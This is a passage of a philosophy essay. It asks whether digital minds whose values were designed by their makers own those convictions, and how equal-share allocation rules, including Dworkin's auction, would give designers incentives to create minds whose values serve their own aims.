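The condition rules out hypnotising a boat-lover into loving cathedrals. Its implications are less clear for a mind that has loved cathedrals from the start, because that mind has never changed its convictions. There are two ways to read Dworkin on this point, and neither he nor Clayton had to choose between them.

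On a narrow reading, the condition protects people's existing convictions from tampering. A new mind has no earlier convictions to protect, so its love of cathedrals counts as genuine. This is awkward for software because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, an owner who deletes a digital mind can replace it at once with a fully developed one. Suppose a designer has a boat-loving mind and wants a cathedral-loving one. On the narrow reading, the new conviction isn't genuine if he rewrites the mind's values, but it is if he deletes the mind and switches on a cathedral-lover, even though the two resulting minds may have identical convictions. The deletion may be a far worse wrong, but on this reading that doesn't make the new mind's convictions any less genuine.

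On a broad reading, the condition covers how any conviction becomes a person's own, including the convictions she starts with. The cathedral minds then own none of their convictions until they have reflected, which gives the opponent his conclusion. But it seems the same is true of many human beings. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994), a critique of Dworkin, argues that he concentrates on profound ethical convictions and overlooks how often people hold fairly unreflective ones, which the law inevitably helps to shape. A woman who has kept her village's religion for sixty years without comparing it to anything else fails the broad test. Yet nobody thinks she should get a smaller share, or that the state defers to the village priest when it lets her spend her own money on candles.

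According to the same critique, Dworkin concedes that people may come to endorse what paternalists did to them, then places arbitrary limits on such endorsement. That charge seems too strong. Someone who endorses her piano lessons after hearing other music and trying other hobbies has considered alternatives in a way that a hypnotised person hasn't, and that difference isn't arbitrary. But the critique's point about unreflective convictions shows that a state can't make reflection a condition of receiving a share. If reflection matters, it bears on whether a conviction is fully a person's own, which may be a question of degree.

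### Judging the mind as it is now

Philosophers of autonomy disagree about whether a desire counts as someone's own because of her present state of mind or because of how she came to be in it. If only the present matters, a desire is her own when it fits with the rest of what she wants and believes. A gambler's longing to bet doesn't meet this condition if he wishes he didn't have it, but a chess player's love of chess does if she is glad of it.

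Shulman and Bostrom describe similar requirements in the debate over which satisfied preferences make a life go better. Some theorists count only preferences that a person endorses, perhaps through a second-order preference (a preference about which preferences to have). Others count only preferences rooted in the person's psychology and behaviour, for example in a disposition to smile when things go well or feel stressed when they don't. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet such requirements.

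A designer could certainly make a mind that wants a cathedral built, is glad that it wants this, and feels pleased by progress and worried by delays. Someone might object that the designer also wrote the gladness. One could then ask whether the mind approves of its gladness, but the designer could have written that approval too, and each further level of approval would take only a little more work.

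This doesn't refute the view that only the present matters. Its supporters may accept that a designer can create a mind with convictions of its own, just as they can create one with a good memory. Their view also has a practical advantage, because a government could apply it by examining the mind as it is now, without records of how a firm trained it.

It even suggests that digital minds would suit Dworkin's auction better than people do. Reich (2014), in *Equality of Resources*, criticises Dworkin for ignoring what human preferences are like. They aren't fully rational, they keep changing, and they don't always reflect a person's view of what sort of life is worth living. A castaway who thinks drink is ruining him may still bid his clamshells on brandy. Reich concludes that the auction can't establish the real value of goods, because the prices depend on bids like his. A designer could make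 minds whose bids never departed from their convictions, so their bids would escape this criticism. (Reich discusses only human beings.)

If convictions are one's own when one's bids match them, then the cathedral minds' convictions are more their own than the castaways' are. Most people will find this hard to accept, probably because they value a castaway's struggle with brandy as part of how he finds out what he thinks. He may decide that temperance was his mother's idea and that he likes brandy after all. A mind whose wants never conflict with its convictions has fewer chances to discover that it disagrees with its designer.

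### Does the past matter?

The opponent can respond that whether a mind's values are its own depends on how it got them. On a modest version of this view, a mind's convictions are not its own if it would disown them on learning their origin. A cathedral mind that was horrified by the whole story would fail this test. But a careful designer would make sure that the story didn't bother the mind, and we would then learn no more from this test than from one of the mind's present state.

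A stronger version requires that the mind actually formed its convictions by reasoning, whatever it would now say about them. Its plausibility depends on whether a conviction is more like a friendship, which requires a particular past, or a skill, which doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom list loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of past interaction as constituents of friendship. A designer could give two minds loyalty and understanding before they met, but could give them only false memories of a shared past. A mind that can do calculus the moment it starts up, however, has that skill, and few people would say that the ability really belongs to its programmer.

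The defender thinks owning a conviction is like having a skill, and the opponent thinks it is like having a friend, which requires a shared past. Both views have some merit. A mind that can explain why cathedrals matter, answer objections and apply its view to new cases has a competence that doesn't depend on its origins. But people also speak of arriving at a conviction or earning an opinion, and a mind can't have earned an opinion it was created with.

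Copying limits how much the opponent can gain from a historical test of whether a mind's values are its own. Suppose a digital mind starts with broad interests, spends twenty years comparing ways of life, and becomes a passionate cathedral-builder. Its conviction passes any such test. The islander who wants a cathedral then makes thirteen copies of it. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If the copies are instances of the original, they share its twenty years. If they are new people, the opponent has to say that the original owns its conviction and the copies don't, though all of them have the same reasons and seem to remember the same years of thought.

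Even if he is willing to say that, the nine other islanders won't feel much better about it. The copies claim as many shares as the designed minds did, and the cathedral gets built. The islander found a mind that already had the convictions he wanted and copied it, without writing anyone's convictions himself. So a designer can exploit equal shares using convictions that formed in an unobjectionable way, and a historical account of autonomy doesn't capture what the nine object to.

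### Four ways to love a cathedral

Philosophers debating free will often use stories in which a manipulator arranges someone's character, and they compare those stories with ordinary life to see at what point the person stops being responsible. The same method can test whether a conviction is somebody's own, as in the four invented cases below.

1. Nora happens to grow up beside a stonemason's yard. At twenty she considers shipbuilding and medicine, and she decides that nothing is more worth doing than building a cathedral.
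2. Tess has the same childhood and makes the same decision, but her father wanted a cathedral, and he bought the house beside the yard in the hope that she would take to it.
3. Ida's father can predict exactly which experiences will produce which convictions. He arranges her childhood accordingly. At twenty she weighs the same careers as Nora, for the same reasons, and decides as he knew she would.
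4. A cathedral mind begins its existence with the conviction and the reasons that Ida has at twenty, because its designer wanted a cathedral.

Nora's conviction is her own if anybody's is. Tess differs from her only in having a father with hopes, as many parents have, so Tess's conviction seems to be her own too. Ida reasons just as Tess does, and her father's greater confidence in the result doesn't change her thinking. The cathedral mind has the same conviction and reasons as Ida, but reached them sooner. If none of these differences matters, the cathedral mind owns its conviction as fully as Nora owns hers.

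The opponent can instead start from the judgement that the cathedral mind's conviction is really its designer's and work back to the human cases. Ida's father also instilled her conviction, but more slowly, and Tess's father did so less reliably. Nobody instilled Nora's, but she didn't choose where she grew up any more than Tess did. If none of these differences matters, Nora's conviction isn't her own either. Equal shares are then as empty for human beings as for digital minds, and the opponent loses his reason for singling out designers.

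Since few people will accept that about Nora, the opponent has to find a difference that matters. Dworkin's requirement of reflection offers one between Ida and the cathedral mind, because Ida spent some time comparing lives, whereas the mind began with the result. The opponent could plausibly rely on this difference, but a designer could easily remove it by giving the mind broader interests and an afternoon to compare cathedrals with ships and medicine, having checked beforehand what it would decide.

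The other promising difference is that Tess's father might have ended up with a doctor, while Ida's father was bound to get a builder. This doesn't seem to make Ida's conviction any less her own, because she thought about it as carefully as Tess did. But it gives her father a kind of power over her that Tess's father lacked.

These answers are consistent if owning a conviction and being under someone's control are separate matters. Ida's conviction is her own even though her father caused it, and a cathedral mind that had reflected would likewise own the convictions its designer gave it. The charge of emptiness depends on the two being incompatible, so that deferring to the designer's choice rules out deferring to the mind. If they are compatible, the envy test does measure what the cathedral minds think, but the nine islanders can still complain that one man arranged for the minds to think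 it.

A fifth case supports this. Suppose a damaged file accidentally produces a mind identical to the cathedral mind. Its conviction is no more the product of reflection than its twin's, but nobody has any power over it. It would be strange for a state to distinguish the two minds by asking which one really believes in cathedrals, because they would give the same answers for the same reasons. The difference is that somebody stands to gain from one of them. This is a fact about the designer's position, and the state could respond by limiting what designers may do, without doubting the mind's sincerity.

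### Attachments as part of the situation

The defender might also appeal to Dworkin's parameters, the circumstances that partly define a person's challenge of living well. In Clayton's account, these include being human, having certain capacities and attachments, and having a just share of resources. For someone born into a family of fishermen, loyalty to her family may be a parameter, and her task is then to live well given that loyalty.

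On this approach, a designed mind's love of cathedrals would be part of its situation, not its answer to the challenge. The mind would still have to decide what style of cathedral to build, with whom, and what to do when the money ran out, so it could identify value for itself within those limits. This seems reasonable if the leaning, though strong, leaves much of the mind's life open. It seems much less reasonable if the designer has also fixed the style, the colleagues and the response to bankruptcy, because the mind then has no part of its life left to work out.

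Dworkin also thinks that a life can go well even if something is wrong with its background. Justice is what Clayton calls a "soft" parameter for him, so having an unjustly large share doesn't by itself make a person's life worthless. Dworkin doesn't think less of Michelangelo's great works because the Medici paid for them. He also gives the example of a child whose parents used an unjustly high income to buy the treatment that saved her life. By analogy, a mind might live splendidly by its values even if its designer acted wrongly in choosing them. Its achievements would be no less real, and it would be false and cruel to tell it that its life was a fraud.

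The defender doesn't have to accept the challenge model to say this. Dworkin held that equal resources could rest instead on two simpler principles, which he thought fewer people would dispute: it matters equally how each human life goes, and each person has a special responsibility for their own life. If this responsibility concerns what one does from now on, a digital mind can take it up as soon as it starts to act, whoever wrote its first desires. If it covers only the lives people choose, as Clayton's wording of the principle suggests, then it applies less strongly to a locked mind, and an opponent could say that the designer should bear some of the responsibility. That would be a reason to charge the designer for the cathedral, but not to take away the mind's share of resources.

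### Minds made to serve

Minds designed to love cathedrals are a fanciful case. Customers are more likely to want minds that are happy to work for them, and philosophers such as Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about designers who make such minds. The disagreement over willing servants is partly about whether their willingness is their own.

Shulman and Bostrom's remarks on digital minds suggest two replies to the worry that designed values are not the mind's own. The first is that a digital mind has no default course of development, so there is no natural, unservile mind for the designer to have corrupted. The second is that a digital mind could be free of inner conflict. When a human servant seems content, we suspect that training or fear has suppressed other wishes, which might surface if she were free. A designer might build a digital mind so unified that it has no suppressed wishes and would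 still want to serve if it were freed.

If a mind has no buried wishes, one common objection to its servitude fails, but how much this excuses depends on how the mind came to have none. Suppose a firm trains a thousand candidate minds, discards any that show resentment, and sells one that shows none. Or suppose it takes a mind with some interest in its own projects and trains that interest away. In both cases the finished mind has no suppressed self to liberate because the firm made sure of it, so the mind's contentment is no evidence that service suits it. Here, unlike in the case of the copies, we learn something important from the mind's history that we couldn't learn by examining the finished mind.

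The lack of a default is a weaker reply, because the designer could have chosen many values that weren't servile. The designer might say that serving people is as good a purpose as any other, and many nurses and teachers would agree that it is a good one. But wanting to help people is different from wanting whatever one's owner wants, and this difference matters a great deal under equal resources.

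Suppose the islander builds thirteen minds whose only wish is that he should get his way, and each receives a share. They will spend their shares on a cathedral if he wants one, and on a harbour if he changes his mind. He therefore controls their shares for as long as he lives, whereas a designer who builds cathedral-lovers chooses their values only once and would face thirteen opponents if he later lost his faith.

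Applying the envy test to a servant of this kind also adds nothing to checking its owner's preferences. The servant would prefer the shepherd's bundle to its own if its owner said he wanted the sheep, so its preferences between bundles simply repeat his. The charge of emptiness is much more convincing here than in the case of the cathedral, because a cathedral-lover has a view about what is worth doing, even if somebody else gave it that view, while the servant has only a rule for finding out what its owner thinks.

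A liberal can't simply refuse to recognise obedience as a conception of the good, since some people choose it. A monk may vow to obey his abbot and give the monastery everything he owns. But the monk has a view about why obedience is worthwhile, and if he found out the abbot was selling the chalices to pay gambling debts, he could conclude that this was not the life he had vowed to live. His devotion depends on what he believes about its object. A servant mind that would keep obeying its owner no matter what it learned about them is not devoted in this sense.

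That suggests asking what the mind would do if it discovered that the cathedral would collapse onto the village, or that its owner was a crook. This test relies neither on the mind's approval of itself nor on its history. If nothing the mind could learn would change its aim, it is hard to describe that aim as a conviction about what is worth doing. If relevant facts would change it, the aim depends partly on the mind's judgement, even if a designer gave it the standards by which it judges. But a designer who controls what a mind learns can give it excellent judgement and still keep every awkward fact from it. The test also doesn't settle how responsive a mind has to be, since stubborn people have convictions too.

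People who object to implanted servility may feel differently about implanted virtue. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind could start with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motivation to do right. If a mind's values are its own only when they come from its own reflection, implanted honesty is no more its own than implanted obedience. Few people would want the designer to leave honesty out for that reason. This suggests that the objection to servile minds is partly to servility itself. A liberal can explain that objection without ranking ways of life, because an honest mind respects everyone else's claims, whereas a servile one gives its own share to one person.

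### Asking a mind whether it agrees

Companies already train AI systems towards values the companies chose. It is unsettled whether any of these systems is a digital mind, but a developer who thought one might be could reasonably want it to endorse its values as well as act on them. Suppose the developer writes down the intended values and the reasons for each, trains the mind on the document, and then asks the mind whether it agrees.

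Giving a digital mind reasons for its values is better than instilling those values without explanation. A mind can more easily meet Dworkin's requirement of reflection if it knows what it is supposed to value and why, and can notice when a reason is bad. But if training a mind on a document that gives these reasons makes it likely to agree with the document, it will probably endorse the values whether the reasons are good or poor. How much its endorsement counts therefore depends on whether the developer left it able to refuse.

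The developer could learn more by running tests whose results might embarrass it. It could show the mind the best arguments against the document. It could also train similar minds on rival documents. If each mind defended its own document, that would suggest that training had produced the agreement. If the minds tended to criticise the same passages, that would suggest that they were judging the reasons, though it wouldn't be proof, because they might share a bias from other parts of their training. The developer could also ask each version of the mind for objections and change the document when the objections were good. These are suggestions, not reports of what any company does.

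These checks would show whether the mind can disagree with the people who made it, and whether those people pay attention when it does. They would not identify a value that nobody had influenced, but humans may not have such values either.

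## How an allocation rule changes which minds get made

Whether or not the cathedral minds own their convictions, a designer who knows the allocation rule can work out which minds it will pay him to make. The thirteen minds in the earlier example cost their builder nothing. Suppose instead that the ten islanders hold 1,000 units, 100 each, and that a new mind costs 2 units to make. (These figures and those in the later examples are illustrations, except where they come from a named author.)

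The builder orders ten minds on credit. The island now has twenty claimants, so an equal share falls from 100 units to 50. He and his minds hold 550. After he pays the 20 he owes, 530 go into the cathedral, compared with 100 if he had made no minds.

He would do better still by making more than ten minds. The first raises his side's holdings from 100 units to about 182, or two shares out of eleven, so it would be worth making at any cost below about 82 units. Each further mind adds less, because part of its share comes from his own side. If each mind costs 2 units, he does best by making 57, which leaves 752 units for the cathedral and about 15 for each of the other islanders.

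The others can make the same calculation. If all ten people make ten minds each, the island has 110 claimants. Each person and their ten minds together hold 100 units, or 80 after paying for the minds, so everyone has less to spend on their aims than at the start. But someone who refuses while the other nine build gets one share out of a hundred, which is 10 units. He would have 80 if he built too, so even an islander who thinks the practice is mad has a strong reason to take part.

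The outcome is worse if people can choose how many minds to make. They stop only when each islander has made 44, because then nobody gains by making one more or one fewer. There are now 450 claimants, each share is worth about 2.2 units, and each side has 12 units left after making its minds. It is like a raffle with a fixed prize, where it makes sense for each person to buy more tickets until the tickets together cost nearly as much as the prize. Of the original 1,000 units, 880 have gone on making minds. Someone who thinks it good that 440 new minds exist may not call this a waste, but none of the islanders made them for that reason.

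### Which values the rule rewards

The builder gains only if his minds will spend their shares on something he also wants. If he makes ten minds that each want their own boat, they spend their 50 units on boats, and he has 30 left for his cathedral instead of the 100 he would otherwise have had. Equal shares therefore discourage him from making minds with private aims and encourage him to make minds with aims he shares. A cathedral is ideal because one building satisfies everybody who wants it. A religious mission or a political campaign would work nearly as well.

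A boat merchant could profit from making the boat-lovers without caring about boats himself. They would bring 500 units to his shop, and minds that wanted a new boat every year would bring him even more. Both he and the cathedral builder benefit from the shares given to the minds they make, the merchant by receiving money and the builder by getting a project finished.

The nine lose out in these examples because the new minds bring no resources. If each mind added 100 units to the common stock, the island would have 2,000 units, every share would still be 100, and the nine would lose nothing. The cathedral would get 1,080. So the rule may give a designer just as much reason to choose minds' values when the new minds make nobody poorer.

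### Would another rule steer less?

A designer can also choose *k*, the amount of resources a mind needs for one unit of welfare. A mind's welfare is then its resources divided by *k*. For humans *k* is 1. A mind with a *k* of 4 has expensive tastes, as Louis does, and a mind with a *k* of 0.25 is easily pleased. Ten such minds, all of whom want the cathedral, join the ten islanders, and the island applies one of three rules.

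| Rule | Minds with *k* = 4 | Minds with *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 50 per mind, 50 per human; cathedral gets 530 | 50 per mind, 50 per human; cathedral gets 530 |
| Equal welfare | 80 per mind, 20 per human; cathedral gets 800 | 20 per mind, 80 per human; cathedral gets 260 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0 per mind, 100 per human; cathedral gets 80 | 100 per mind, 0 per human; cathedral gets 980 |

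A rule that equalizes welfare gives most of the resources to minds that are hard to satisfy, so a designer would make his minds as hard to satisfy as he could. Minds with a *k* of 99 would get 990 of the 1,000 units.

The rule of greatest total welfare has the opposite effect, because a unit of resources produces four times as much welfare in an easily pleased mind as in a human. Under this rule, a designer only needs to make minds with a slightly lower *k* than everyone else's. Minds with a *k* of 0.99 would take everything from humans, and a rival designer's minds with a *k* of 0.98 would then take everything from them. The number of minds doesn't matter, since one such mind would take as much as ten together.

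That last result is extreme because the example assumes that a mind's thousandth unit does it as much good as its first. If welfare grew only with the square root of resources divided by *k*, maximizing total welfare would give each easily pleased mind 80 units and each human 20, the reverse of the split under equal welfare. Designers would still compete to make easily pleased minds.

Shulman and Bostrom describe the same effect when they discuss a universal basic income. If a state rationed the income so that everyone benefited equally per unit spent, the money would flow to digital minds with low costs of living, because the same amount could support one of them for a year or a human for a day. They think that on a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to give everything to such minds. They discuss what people would owe these minds, but not which minds the rule would encourage people to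 make.

An allocation rule can also discourage people from creating new minds. Nicholas Agar argues that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would outweigh their own. People who expected to lose everything to easily pleased minds would try hard to stop anyone from making them. A rule may therefore encourage designers who share the new minds' aims while alarming everybody else, and the result depends on who controls the technology.

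If new minds got no share, the cathedral builder would have 80 units left after paying for his ten minds, so he wouldn't make them. But new minds would then have to support themselves by working, and a different sort of maker would profit from them. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if firms keep producing digital minds until wages only just cover the cost of running them, wages will fall towards machine subsistence level. The most profitable minds would be those that need little and are happy to work for it. This rule also denies any claim to beings who, by assumption, matter for their own sake.

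Reserving a fixed portion for each group doesn't remove the effect either. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that giving humans 0.01 per cent of a vastly richer world, and highly efficient digital minds the rest, might be nearly ideal for both. A reserve protects humans from dilution. But suppose the island set aside 500 units for its ten humans and 500 for its digital minds, however many there were. The first person to make a cathedral mind would have his own 50 units and the mind's 500, and others would soon make minds to get a share of the 500.

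Equal resources is the only one of the three rules in the table under which a designer gains nothing by altering *k*. This is an advantage, but the rule instead rewards designers for making large numbers of minds that agree with them.

### When a costly taste looks like a handicap

Even this advantage depends on treating a high *k* as a taste rather than a handicap, and it isn't obvious which it is. A mind might need a lot of marble to be happy because it loves marble, or because its designer made it bad at being happy.

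The economist John Roemer thought the distinction would collapse for human beings too. May (1995) explains Roemer's argument in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*. If two people have different preferences, there must be some reason, such as their endorphin levels or the connections in their brains. If enough of these reasons are counted as internal resources, the two people have the same preferences but different resources. Equalising resources would then mean equalising welfare.

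For human beings, this is a claim about what a complete science might show, but a digital mind's *k* could be a number in a file. If the islanders counted that number as an internal resource, minds with a *k* of 4 would again be entitled to 80 units, which would restore the designer's reason to make them.

Dworkin avoids this because, as with Louis, he counts a preference as a handicap only if its owner wants to be rid of it, as in May's example of nicotine. But this gives an unscrupulous designer a different incentive, to make minds that crave marble and hate the craving. He wouldn't necessarily profit, because compensation depends on what people would have insured against, and May thinks hardly anyone would have insured against a cultivated craving like nicotine addiction. A claim based on an implanted craving is harder to dismiss, since nobody cultivated it.

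Lack of talent is a more likely loophole, since Dworkin does expect people to insure against it. Suppose the insurance pays 30 units to anyone who can't earn a living, and the builder makes ten cathedral minds that can't. The payments total 300 units, leaving 35 for each of the twenty claimants. Each mind therefore has 65, and the cathedral gets 665 units instead of 530.

However, the insurance partly corrects itself, because payments would shrink as designers made more minds that qualified for them. May explains that cover against a very common misfortune is a poor purchase because, with so many claims, the premium uses up most of the payment. When half the island can't earn, a payment of 30 costs everybody 15, so sensible castaways would buy less cover.

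Insuring against *k* itself would go wrong in another way, by sending resources to the easily pleased. In one of Roemer's examples, Andrea gets more pleasure from corn than Bob because she has more endorphins. If the two had insured in advance against an unlucky draw of endorphins, they would have arranged for Andrea to get more corn than Bob, since she benefits more from it. Similarly, with the square-root version of welfare, castaways who didn't know whether they would turn out to be humans or minds with a *k* of 0.25 would choose to give each mind 80 units and each human 20. Such a mind therefore gets 50 units if the island ignores *k*, 20 if it equalises welfare, and 80 if it insures against *k*, so only ignoring *k* gives designers no reason to adjust it.

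### How new tastes change prices

A designer can affect other people's lives through prices as well as through the size of shares. Suppose the island has 100 units of land and 100 units of compute, meaning the use of computers. Ten humans each have a budget of 1 and always spend 0.8 on land and 0.2 on compute. Total spending is 8 on land and 2 on compute, so a unit of land costs 0.08 and a unit of compute costs 0.02. Each human gets 10 units of both.

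Ten digital minds arrive, also with a budget of 1 each. If they want only compute, total spending on compute rises from 2 to 12, and each human still gets 10 units of land but only 1.67 units of compute. If they want only land, total spending on land rises from 8 to 18, and each human still gets 10 units of compute but only 4.44 units of land.

Both outcomes pass the envy test. Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone could have bought anyone else's bundle and chose not to. But the humans prefer the first outcome. If we measure their satisfaction with the formula that best fits their spending (land to the power 0.8 times compute to the power 0.2), the first outcome is as good for them as 7 units of each good, and the second is as good as 5.2. Newcomers with the humans' own tastes would have left them with 5 of each, so in this example the humans do better with newcomers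 whose tastes differ from theirs.

The designer's choice also affects some humans much more than others. Suppose one of the ten humans is a mathematician who spends 0.8 of her budget on compute and 0.2 on land. Before any digital minds arrive, she has about 31 units of compute. Ten compute-loving minds would leave her with 6, while ten land-loving minds would leave her compute unchanged but take more than half of everyone's land. A designer who disliked mathematics could make it expensive by creating compute-loving minds, without lobbying against it, and the allocation rule would still treat every bidder alike.

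A defender of equal resources will reply that prices are meant to work this way, because compute the mathematician uses is unavailable to others who want it. This reply is reasonable if the others simply happen to want it.

### Alexander and Schwarzschild's objection

The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Maimon Schwarzschild argued in 1987 that equality of resources isn't neutral. Like Dworkin, they rejected equality of welfare, but they thought he had no neutral way to stop his own theory from turning into it. They concluded that liberalism is better understood as part of a particular theory of the good than as a principle that stands above such theories. May sets out two of their arguments and thinks only one works.

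In the first, three castaways gang up on Leroy, who badly wants coconuts and will spend 98 of his 100 clamshells on them. Arthur, Martha and Maud enjoy hurting him, so they put in 33 shells each and bid 99 for all the coconuts. May replies that this misunderstands the auction, because Leroy can ask the auctioneer to split the coconuts into smaller lots, and three people with 300 shells between them can't outbid him on every lot.

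May's reply is convincing for Leroy and his three enemies. Suppose there are 1,000 coconuts, all sold at the same price. Even if the three spend every shell they have on coconuts, Leroy's 98 shells still buy about 246. But the reply depends on the gang having a limited number of shells. If they make six digital minds that love coconuts, and each mind receives 100 shells like everybody else, Leroy gets 98 coconuts. With thirty minds, he gets 29. The minds have nothing against him, and there is no syndicate for the auctioneer to forbid. If Leroy needs coconuts to survive, as in one version of the example, Dworkin could treat his unusual body as a handicap and compensate him, but Leroy has no claim to compensation if he merely loves them.

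May finds the second argument more pressing. Dworkin says that nobody can insure against having expensive tastes, because that would be insuring against being the person one is. Alexander and Schwarzschild reply that this overlooks the problem of "having tastes that later become expensive". The mathematician on the island is the same person before and after the compute-loving minds arrive. Although her taste is part of her, its price is one of her circumstances, and Dworkin's theory is supposed to compensate people for bad circumstances.

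May uses Dworkin's account of the auction to reconstruct what he would say. The raw materials on the island and the tastes of the other bidders are background facts, which the auction uses to establish what anything is worth. If the castaways compensated people for living among neighbours with inconvenient tastes, they would have no fixed baseline for measuring an equal share.

May sees two difficulties with this. First, it allows some circumstances to go uncompensated, so the distinction between a person and her circumstances can't by itself explain why handicaps deserve compensation and expensive tastes don't. Second, Dworkin does let background facts count for talent. If many people want impressionist paintings, a taste for them becomes expensive and an ability to paint like Monet becomes valuable. Dworkin lets the painter insure against the possibility that nobody wants such pictures,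 so May asks why the collector can't insure against the possibility that everybody does.

Designed minds add a third difficulty, which May doesn't discuss. It seemed reasonable to treat other people's tastes as background facts because nobody had arranged them. But a designer who can add bidders with whatever tastes he likes decides where the fixed point is. Giving the mathematician her insurance wouldn't solve the problem. If the island compensated people whenever their tastes became more expensive, it would soon be paying for expensive tastes in general, and designers would again gain by making minds with a *k* of 4. Dworkin can either leave people exposed to prices that a designer has set, or protect them and let designers exploit the common fund.

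How much this damages neutrality depends on the role Dworkin gives it. May notes that Dworkin contrasts a liberalism based on neutrality with one based on equality, and prefers the second. He still keeps neutrality, listing the ethical neutrality of the state among the leading ideas of liberal equality in a later essay, and Patten finds a version of it in *Sovereign Virtue*. Since neutrality was never the foundation of his liberalism, Dworkin could accept that the line between collectors and painters rests on a judgement about what equality requires. Alexander and Schwarzschild would say that this is their point, because someone had to make the judgement. The steering effect doesn't settle that dispute, but it makes it more important where the line is drawn.

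### Lying about what one wants

For decades, economists have studied a related problem in which people misstate their preferences to get a better division. The preferences in these models include attitudes to risk. Someone is risk-averse if she would rather have half a cake for certain than toss a coin for all of it.

Most of these rules are bargaining rules, and the best known is John Nash's. Each side scores every possible deal, and the rule picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) illustrates it with a country that wants to join the European Union. The country and the EU are negotiating the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods until it joins. If neither side minds risk, the Nash rule sets the tariff at one half. If the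 country is risk-averse, so that its score is the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at one third.

The country can therefore get a better deal by pretending not to mind risk. So can the Union, and in Kıbrıs's example each side does best to pretend this whatever the other does. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved that the same holds whenever two people divide a single good and neither may claim to enjoy risk. Both then claim not to mind risk, and the good is split equally.

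Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, allowed several goods, so that people could also lie about which ones they preferred. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, he proved that the outcomes in which neither person could gain by changing their lie alone include every "constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium" for the people's true preferences. In such an equilibrium, roughly, everyone has the same budget and prices adjust until demand matches supply. Dworkin's auction is meant to produce the same kind of outcome, and Arnsperger (1997), in *Reformulating Equality of Resources*, describes Dworkin's theory in almost these terms. So two people who lie about their preferences under one of these bargaining rules can reach the same allocation as honest bidders in the auction.

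Lahiri's *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities* later extended the result to a rule that picks fair allocations, which economists generally define as efficient divisions that pass the envy test. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proved it for any number of people under a rule that puts everyone's welfare on a common scale and maximises the total. He also found conditions under which dishonest reports can lead only to equal resources, leaving aside cases in which people choose their reports at random. Without such conditions there may be other outcomes, so the theorems show only that lying can lead back to equal resources.

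These results suggest that even dishonest people may reach the outcome Dworkin favours, but they all limit the lies people can tell. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, shows how much depends on that limit. He keeps everyone's ranking of the goods fixed but lets people claim to enjoy risk. In his example, two people divide two goods, and the first is more risk-averse. If both are honest, the Nash rule gives the first person a third of everything. If people may only claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, the first person gets half. If they may also claim to enjoy risk, any share for the first person between a quarter and a half is possible.

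Which of these happens may depend on who moves first. Gómez points out that a person who could credibly commit to a set of preferences could pick the outcome. The first person would pick a half, and the second would limit the first to a quarter. Ordinary negotiators find this hard because everybody knows they can drop the pretence once the other side calls their bluff. A designer can commit much more credibly by building a mind that really has the preferences.

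### Honest bids from designed minds

The usual remedy for lying is a truthful mechanism, a procedure in which each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to her. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

When there are few bidders in Dworkin's auction, a bidder can gain by misrepresenting her preferences. Suppose Ann wants to spend half her budget on land and half on compute, and Bob, the only other bidder, spends 0.8 of his on land. There are again 100 units of each. If Ann bids honestly, she gets a bundle as good for her as 52.4 units of each good. If she bids as though she wanted to spend 0.62 on land, she gets one as good as 53.5. The gain is about 2 per cent, and it would shrink to almost nothing with hundreds of bidders. By contrast, the cathedral builder got more than five times as much for his project by adding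 honest bidders.

A perfect lie detector would stop Ann but not the builder, because his minds really do want the cathedral. It would also fail in Kıbrıs's example if the rule used the negotiator's preferences and the risk-averse country sent a digital mind that sincerely didn't mind risk. The tariff would then go back up from a third to a half.

The island announces its rule, then the designer decides which minds to make and what they will want, the minds bid, and the rule divides the goods. A truthful mechanism removes the minds' reasons to bid dishonestly, given the preferences they have. But the designer chooses those preferences before the minds bid, and he judges the result by his own preferences. He might even prefer a truthful auction, since it guarantees that his minds will ask for exactly what he made them want.

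It is hard to see how any allocation rule could remove a creator's incentive to choose what new minds want while treating those minds as equals. If a new mind can spend its share as it likes, the spending depends on what it wants, so anyone who cares how the share is spent has a reason to care what the mind wants. Giving every mind identical rations would weaken this link, but minds could still trade or pool them. A society could make the incentive too weak to act on, for instance by charging creators, but that changes the cost of making a mind, not how resources are divided.

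Economists would normally test for distortion by comparing the outcome with everyone's true preferences. This test detects a fault when Ann lies, because she and Bob could both gain by trading afterwards. It detects no fault when the builder fills the island with cathedral minds, because the goods have gone to the minds that wanted them, no trade could make everyone better off, and nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle.

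## Evidence on which values spread

The islanders in the invented examples respond to the allocation rule by calculating their financial gains and losses. Real people may not, and the best evidence about how they respond comes from governments that pay parents. A child payment is much smaller than an equal share, but in both cases a general rule grants money because a new person has arrived, and someone who already exists decides how to spend it.

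### Paying people to have children

In 1988 the Canadian province of Quebec began paying families up to C$8,000 after the birth of a child. Milligan (2005), in *Subsidizing the Stork*, compared families before and after the change, inside and outside Quebec, and across family types, and found that the payment had a strong effect on births. Gershoni, Gihleb and colleagues (2025), in *Adjustments to Reduced Cash Transfers*, give his result as a 2.6 per cent rise in fertility for every C$1,000.

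Milligan (2002), in *Québec's Baby Bonus*, estimated that the bonus cost more than C$15,000 for each child who would not otherwise have been born. That is nearly twice the largest payment any family received, because the province also paid for births that would have happened anyway.

Economists have disagreed about whether payments like this lead women to have more children or only to have them sooner. This matters here because having children sooner hardly changes who makes up the next generation. Malak, Rahman and Yip, in *Baby Bonus, anyone?*, looked at how many children Quebec women had in total and found both a temporary and a permanent effect.

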